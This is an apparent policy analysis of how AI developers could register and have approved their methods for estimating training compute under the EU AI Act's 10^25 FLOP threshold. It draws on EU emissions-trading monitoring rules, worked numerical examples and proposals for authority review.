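For the last six weeks, chip-hours give 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP and the token log gives 1.4 × 10^24. Version 3, if the authority approves it, applies only from 27 June, so the first six weeks stay at 2.2 × 10^24 and the total is 9.6 × 10^24. The provider might object that the old method must have been wrong in those weeks too, which would make the total 8.8 × 10^24. Operators do have to correct data they find to be incorrect, but the authority would first want to know why the methods disagree. Some of the chip time may have gone to model tests, which don't count, or the token log may have missed some attempts. A 1.6-fold gap between the two methods is not unusual and does not show which is right.

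The choice of method thus determines whether the model crosses the legal threshold. The Commission's current guidelines would let the provider document only the lower figure. With a registered method, the authority would see both results, and that the provider proposed the second method after its total under the first had passed 10^25. Article 16 of the MRR is a useful precedent because it requires a record of every change, including a description, the reason, and the dates when the operator reported it, the authority replied and the new version took effect.

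Approving version 3 wouldn't settle whether the model is above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, because even an estimate accurate to ±5% would allow a true value of up to 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP. An authority that treats uncertain cases as above the threshold would keep the provider under the systemic-risk duties.

Training teams change something almost every day, so a compute version of Article 15 would have to be short. By analogy with the emissions list, these changes would be significant:

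- adding a compute component, such as private synthetic data;
- switching between the hardware-based and the architecture-based method;
- using a different number format in the calculation;
- moving to another accuracy tier.

Renting more chips of the same type or running for longer would only need a notice, provided that the plan's method still fits. Restarting after a crash would not need even a notice. Emissions authorities can accept a yearly list of such minor changes, but many training runs would end before a yearly list arrived, so a monthly one would make more sense. The authority might have to approve significant changes, or it might only receive them. If it only received them, somebody would still need to decide which of two parallel figures counts.

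### Runs that do not fit the form

**Continuous training.** Some providers may move from separate runs to updating one model continuously, so that they never commit chips to a particular run. Erben and colleagues suggest that such a provider should notify when it commits to a training regime that it projects will exceed the threshold within a defined period. The length of that period greatly affects the notification date. Suppose a model stands at 6 × 10^24 FLOP on 1 January and the provider updates it on 512 H100s at 30% utilisation, adding about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP a day. The model will pass the 10^25 threshold at the start of November. The provider would notify in early May if the period is six months, and on 1 January if it is 12 months.

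An emissions plan suits this case rather well, because a power plant also burns fuel with no set end date. The operator keeps one plan in force and reports at fixed intervals. But the emissions count restarts at zero every January, whereas under the European Commission's guidelines a model's compute keeps adding up, and so does any systematic error in measuring it. If the provider's logs were 10% too low, its recorded total would reach the threshold about a month late.

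A company that starts from another company's model skips the design stage and may need few experiments, so less time passes between deciding to train and finishing. Erben and colleagues propose that the company notify once it is reasonably certain that the original model's compute and its own will together exceed the threshold. The Commission's annex also counts the compute used to produce the starting weights.

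Suppose a company adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 8 × 10^24. The addition is 38% of the original compute, more than a third, so the company becomes a provider. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold, so it has to notify. If it added only 2.5 × 10^24, the total would still be above the threshold, at 1.05 × 10^25. But the addition would be 31% of the original, so the company would not become a provider under the Commission's indicative criterion. The original provider's model would still stand at 8 × 10^24, so apparently nobody would have to notify.

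The compute plan for such a model needs a component for the inherited compute, and the company can only copy that figure, with its error, from the original provider. This is like relying on a gas supplier's meter, which the MRR allows. If the original figure is accurate to ±30% and the company knows its own compute to ±10%, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 is uncertain by ±22%, almost all of it inherited. Better logs at the company would barely reduce this uncertainty. If the original provider had registered its method, it could publish its total, its uncertainty and the version of its plan along with the weights.

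When a customer fine-tunes a model through the original provider's online service, the provider runs the chips and holds the logs, so it would be better placed than the customer to file. The Commission considers who controls the weights when it decides who has modified a model.

A provider that rents from more than one cloud company should calculate the compute for each contract separately. Suppose it uses 2,048 H100s at one company for 90 days at 40% utilisation, and 4,096 A100s at another for 45 days at 30%. With the Commission's rounded speed of 300 × 10^12 FLOP per second for an A100, the two contracts come to 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 7.7 × 10^24 in total. If the provider put all 6,144 chips into one formula, with the average speed, the average utilisation and 90 days, it would get 8.4 × 10^24. The Commission's formula works only when every chip runs for the whole period.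 Otherwise the provider has to split the time into periods and add the results.

The compute plan would list every contract, much as an emissions plan lists the location of every meter. An authority could then compare the list with the cloud companies' own records, which already contain the number of chips, how they are connected and how long a customer used them. Erben and colleagues warn that such records give only an upper limit on the size of a run. They also estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU could not easily compel the companies to hand the records over. They suggest that providers could instead voluntarily ask their cloud companies for the data as proof of compliance. Such data is weaker evidence when the provider and the cloud company belong to the same group, which is also why an operator in emissions trading has to show that its fuel supplier is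 independent.

A provider could also leave a contract off the list. Baker and colleagues treat checking declared uses of compute and finding undeclared ones as separate tasks, which need different evidence. A registered method helps with checking declared uses, but an authority would need something like a register of large clusters, or a whistleblower, to find undeclared ones.

### Proposals to file training plans in advance

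Several proposals published since 2025 would make developers submit information before training. The strictest is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. Governments would have to report every run above 10^22 FLOP to an international technical body before it began, and provide the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. The body would approve and monitor these runs, which could use only techniques on its list. It would also approve small modifications in advance, so developers would not have to stop for each one. This resembles the MRR's distinction between significant and minor changes.

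The reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP is very low. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, would reach it in about 18 days at 40% utilisation. Unlike the EU, the draft counts either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a run in 32-bit numbers would presumably count double. The draft is meant to stop dangerous training, and the estimate is mainly used to determine which rule applies to a run.

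*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes a more gradual path. Companies would first tell the government about planned frontier runs. Later they would submit a risk assessment before each run, covering the model's expected capabilities, information security and testing plans. In time, regulators might have to approve individual runs, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Auditors of the largest data centres would receive anonymised usage reports, and inspectors would check that these matched what they found on site. Belfield wrote the paper in September 2024, when an American executive order still required companies to report large training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the United States would now have to reintroduce a reporting requirement as the first step.

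*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also argues for early filing. It would require a developer to make a safety case, a structured argument that releasing the model would be acceptably safe, before development begins. The paper draws on American regulation of aircraft, drugs and nuclear power, where a company needs one permit to build a reactor and another to run it.

All three proposals concern whether a run should go ahead. Neither Scher and colleagues nor Belfield would have developers state how uncertain their compute estimate is, and neither would limit how developers can change the estimation method. Erben and colleagues come closest because their lists include the method and its assumptions, but they have no rule for changing the method midway.

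Developers would find it difficult to register an estimation method under the current American arrangement. In 2026 the White House agreed a voluntary framework with AI companies that lets the government review frontier models. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), the administration does not plan to publish the framework, and the public and much of the industry do not know its thresholds or which models it covers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, through a process that may be classified. A developer outside the agreement could not tell from public information whether its next training run would be covered or how to measure it.

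## The case for and against approval by an authority

A provider could register its estimation method without anyone approving it. The authority would date the document, store it and read it only if a dispute arose. The argument for requiring approval as well has five premises:

1. Disputes over method are a large source of error in compute estimates.
2. Settling them is cheaper before anyone knows the result.
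3. An authority can judge whether a method is sound.
4. An approved method stays valid until training ends.
5. The gain is worth the delay.

Approving a monitoring method is different from permitting a training run. In emissions trading the two are closely linked, because a factory's monitoring plan is part of its greenhouse gas permit, according to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*. The AI Act does not require a permit to train a model, so an authority that rejected a method could refuse to accept the resulting figure but would have no obvious power to stop the run.

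### 1. Disputes over method cause large errors

The choice of estimation method can move a model across the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The American company Inflection reported that it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. But Inflection-2.5 outperformed an earlier Inflection model trained with 10^25 FLOP, so Epoch AI assumed that Inflection-2.5 had used at least as much and recorded 10^25.

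A critic would call this a lack of information, since Inflection could have settled the question from its own logs. Among providers with good logs, the largest remaining differences come from definitions, such as whether synthetic data counts. The Commission can settle a definition once for everyone, as it did for synthetic data, without approving anyone's method.

But someone still has to apply the definitions. For a frozen helper model, Erben and colleagues would count only the compute it uses to produce its output. If the helper and the main model learn from each other, the training of both would count. Retraining the helper every few weeks on the main model's latest output fits neither description well, and the choice between them could add or remove the helper's entire training compute. Erben and colleagues would judge new training procedures case by case. Without approval, the provider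 makes that judgement itself, so disputes over method are a real problem for unusual runs near the threshold. For a conventional run, the published rules already settle most questions.

### 2. Disputes are cheaper to settle before the result is known

Once a provider's total stands at 9.6 × 10^24 or 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP depending on the method, the choice of method determines whether the provider has systemic-risk duties, so each side has a reason to defend one answer. Formal enforcement is also slow. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission must send a provider its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply, and open its file on request before it can impose a fine.

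However, a provider knows its chips, planned model and data when it files its method, so it can try both formulas and propose the one that gives the lower result. Approval doesn't remove the incentive to do this, but the authority can ask for both estimates on the planned figures, and the provider can't switch methods later without running both in parallel.

A harder objection is that the authority would read every plan to prevent a few disputes. Suppose reviewing a plan takes 10 staff-days and settling a dispute after training takes 150. Review then saves time if it prevents a dispute in more than one case in 15. Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more. Six are so close to the threshold that a 30% margin leaves their status in doubt. If two of those six would have ended in a dispute, reviewing all 33 plans would take 330 staff-days to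 avoid 300 staff-days spent settling disputes. Reviewing only the six would take 60.

The saving therefore depends on choosing the right plans to read. These would include some that start well below the threshold, because plans can grow.

### 3. An authority can judge the method

Few officials are available to do the reading. Stan put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people in July 2026. A Commission reply to the European Parliament gave a slightly higher figure, over 40 in the safety unit out of more than 140 in the whole Office, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. Together with the unit for regulation and compliance, the enforcement staff came to 71 in August, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. A panel of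 60 independent experts supports them. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, as reported by Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

There are also few developers. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 companies, and Epoch AI could not rule out another 22 models. Suppose providers filed 60 plans a year, each with two significant changes. If a plan took 10 staff-days and a change took 3, the work would take 960 days a year, or about five full-time officials. If a plan took 20 days and a change took 5, it would take nine officials, a quarter of the evaluation unit. That would be a lot for a unit that also has to test models and follow up incidents, but 40 new posts could cover it.

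Emissions authorities handle far more files. According to the Umweltbundesamt's *European Emissions Trading*, Germany had 1,794 installations in 2025 and analysed 27% of its annual reports in detail the year before, which would be roughly 480 reports. The Council of the EU also lists issuing permits, approving plans, enforcing the surrender of allowances and working out each company's free allowances among the authorities' tasks. Authorities don't seem to publish comparable staff numbers, so the number of files per official can't be calculated. Unlike the AI Office, they can also rely on accredited verifiers and the MRR's list of permitted methods.

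Expertise is probably scarcer than staff time. An official who reviews a compute plan needs to know how large training runs work, and most people with that knowledge work for the companies that file the plans. The Office can appoint outside experts for evaluations, but it must consider any contracts they had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even thinner than the Office's own staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that the Office was still building the technical expertise for enforcement.

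An authority also needs access to the information it is asked to judge, some of which is sensitive. Erben and colleagues note that developers may treat their model's architecture and the size of its training data as trade secrets, while utilisation is usually less sensitive. An approval scheme would gather these secrets from several competitors in one office before release, when they are most valuable to a rival or a foreign intelligence service. Baker and colleagues count the exposure of sensitive information and the concentration of power among the main dangers of verifying compliance with AI rules.

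The Commission can already demand much more than a compute plan contains. When it evaluates a model, it may ask for the source code, the weights and the same access the provider's employees have, and it can make the provider stop logging what the evaluators do. Its rules also limit who may see its files. If a provider facing a fine asks for unredacted documents, only named outside lawyers and experts can read them. Those people must tell the Commission if they join the provider, or another company in the same market, within three years of the investigation.

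These safeguards apply to evaluations and fines, so a routine filing would rely on the AI Act's general duty of confidentiality. The authority could reduce the risk by asking for less information. A hardware-based plan would need to list only chips, hours, number formats and utilisation. If officials also needed the architecture-based calculation, they could inspect it on the provider's computers and keep only a record of the result.

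### 4. An approved method stays valid until training ends

An emissions plan for a gas boiler can last for years because the boiler burns fuel in much the same way over time, but AI training methods change faster. Erben and colleagues warn that new approaches can emerge in less than a year, and say that their own recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. If an authority took two months to approve a plan, the training team might already have abandoned the technique the plan described.

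It would help if the authority approved the records a provider keeps instead of the formulas it uses. The plan could require the provider to log the chips and hours used for every job, the number format, and the tokens that each model generates or is trained on. Providers could still keep these records under most later techniques, and an official could use them to recalculate the total under a new rule. The waste-burning plant's approved procedure for checking deliveries is similar.

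With this solution, part of the earlier argument no longer holds. If the records support any formula, the parties can wait to choose one until after training, when both know which formula favours the provider. To avoid this, the authority has to approve the formulas for the main components as well, and accept that the provider will sometimes need to change them.

Some choices have to be made before a run. Erben and colleagues note that if one process counts towards training compute and another doesn't, the provider would have to put them on separate chips, perhaps with some loss of speed. If the processes share chips, no log can separate them afterwards. An authority adds most by checking decisions like this before the run, whatever happens to the formulas.

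### 5. The gain is worth the delay

At the price Erben and colleagues cite, about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, the 2,048 chips in the imaginary run cost about $49,000 a day. If they stood idle for four weeks while an official read the plan, the provider would lose about $1.4 million, or 16% of the cost of the planned 180-day run. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, the loss would be about $2.4 million a day. A late release could cost more than the idle chips in either case.

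Approval need not leave chips idle, though. The authority can read the method while the provider finishes its scaling experiments. If the authority needs longer, the provider can start training and keep parallel records, as emissions operators do while a change to their plan is pending, so the delay means extra bookkeeping. A scheme that made the provider wait for approval before training would be much harder to justify.

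The gain from approval is also limited because the Commission can correct a wrong classification later. Approval mainly shortens the period in which a misclassified model is on the market and its provider has no duty to assess systemic risks or secure the weights. That period could be long if nobody noticed the error. A run of 10^27 FLOP would not be misclassified in this way, so any delay or paperwork would outweigh the gain.

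The five premises are therefore all true only for training runs near the threshold, and only if training can begin before the authority finishes its review. If every large model needed approval, the fifth premise would be false, and often the first would be too.

### Three lighter designs

An authority could get much of the benefit without approving each plan. The designs differ most in what happens when the authority does nothing:

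| Design | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|
| Approval | The provider's figure stays provisional |
| Filing with a right to object | The provider's method stands |
| Standard plan | The published method applies to everyone who adopts it |
| Plan held by the cloud provider | The cloud provider reports chip-hours by its usual method |

Under filing with a right to object, the provider files its method, and the authority has a fixed time, say four weeks, to object with reasons. If it objects, the provider either changes the method or runs both the original and a revised version. This suits a small office, which can read the plans closest to the threshold and ignore the rest, but the office could fall behind in a busy month. If ten plans arrived at once and three officials had 20 working days each, they could review six plans at 10 days per plan, and the other four would pass unread.

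The rule therefore has to define the effect of the authority's silence. Silence could protect a provider that followed its filed method from a fine, while leaving the authority free to correct the figure later. The Nordzucker judgment similarly treated penalties and corrections as separate questions. The protection should lapse if the filing was misleading. The Commission's 2026 regulation already takes this approach to investigations by allowing the Commission to reopen a closed case if its decision rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

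Article 13 of the MRR lets member states allow standardised or simplified monitoring plans and publish templates for them. The authority must still approve a simplified plan, after a simplified assessment of the risks. For compute, the AI Office could go further and let companies adopt its standard plan without review. The plan would fix the boundary, the hardware formula, the source of utilisation figures and the controls on job labels. Outside experts could criticise it because it would be public. Companies that adopted it would report comparable figures without revealing their designs in advance.

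A standard plan would work well for pre-training on a company's own chips but badly for new techniques. The Office would have to revise it often, perhaps twice a year, the interval at which Erben and colleagues would review the threshold itself. Providers might also use either the standard plan or their own method, whichever gave the lower figure. The Office could prevent this by making them choose before training and treating a later switch as a significant change.

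Because many developers rent chips, the duty to hold a monitoring plan could fall on the cloud provider that owns them. The EU made a similar choice in ETS2, a separate emissions trading system for fuel burned in road transport, buildings and some additional sectors. Under the original system's approach, every driver and homeowner would have had to report emissions. The European Commission's 2025 guidance explains that ETS2 instead puts the duty "upstream", on the companies that release fuel for consumption. These companies already keep records of the same fuels for excise duty.

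A fuel supplier under ETS2 has a monitoring plan, accuracy tiers and rules on significant changes, much as a factory does. It also needs a number that a factory doesn't, the scope factor, which is the share of its fuel that goes to users covered by the system:

Emissions = fuel released × scope factor × emission factor

Suppose a supplier sells 1,000 terajoules of heating oil, 90% of it to households and 10% to a factory that already surrenders allowances under the original system. At 74 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule, the supplier is responsible for 1,000 × 0.9 × 74 = 66,600 tonnes. If it counted all the oil, the factory's share would be charged twice. The full formula also converts units and treats biofuels separately.

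The parallel is attractive because a cloud company already records the chips and hours it bills, just as a fuel supplier records taxed fuel. It breaks down in several places:

- A litre of heating oil contains the same carbon whoever burns it, but a chip-hour can yield very different amounts of compute. From billing records alone, a cloud company would know that 2,048 H100s running for 180 days could perform at most 3.15 × 10^25 FLOP. At the usual 20% to 60% utilisation, the figure would lie between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.89 × 10^25, on either side of the threshold.
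- The scope factor would be the share of chip time spent on training a particular model. A cloud company can often recognise a large training run from the number of chips and the network connecting them, but it can't easily tell a final run from an abandoned one.
- Fuel emissions add up across suppliers. If a household buys oil from three companies, each pays for its own share and the total is right. If a developer performs 4 × 10^24 FLOP with each of three cloud companies, its total is 1.2 × 10^25, but none of the three sees a run above the threshold.
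- Some large developers are their own suppliers. Meta, for instance, has announced the purchase of 350,000 H100s, and for its own chips there is no independent company to hold the plan.

ETS2 regulates fuel suppliers because the EU has millions of drivers. That reason also doesn't apply to AI, since the EU has only a few dozen large AI developers. A cloud company would be better suited to supplying data for one part of the monitoring plan than to holding the whole plan. It could certify chips and hours, much as a gas supplier's meter can provide an operator's fuel data, and the developer would remain responsible for utilisation, the boundary and the total.

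### What approval cannot reveal

A company that wants to hide a run won't file a plan for it, so the better way to catch it is to look for the hardware. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies identify large customers, as banks do under anti-money-laundering rules, and that regulators keep a map of big clusters. The size threshold for the map would have to be low. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP per second, equal to about 101,000 H100s. A cluster of about 1,600 H100s, less than a sixtieth of that size, could reach 10^25 FLOP in 180 days at 40% utilisation.

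Approval doesn't detect a falsified log either. Suppose the provider in the earlier examples removed a fifth of the chip-hours from its job records and a fifth of the tokens from its data records. Both methods would then give 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP instead of the true total of 1.05 × 10^25, and their close agreement would look reassuring. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing estimates can't expose fraud when all the inputs come from the provider. They think the authority or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware for direct verification.

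The Commission's evaluation powers would help only in part. An evaluator with the weights could count the model's parameters, which are one input to the architecture-based estimate, but couldn't tell from them how many tokens the model trained on. The access rules mention the infrastructure that hosts the model, which may not be the cluster that trained it, and by the time of an evaluation that cluster may be running another company's job. An independent cloud company's bills would be a better check on the chip-hours, but a provider that trained on its own chips could falsify the chip-hours too.

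People who work on the run could still report violations. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers at AI companies. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes relatively ready to use, though their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. An approved plan could make reporting easier. If the plan requires the provider to log discarded synthetic data, an engineer whose manager orders the log deleted knows that this breaks a specific commitment. Under the current guidelines, the engineer would have to judge whether the company had used its "best judgement" honestly.
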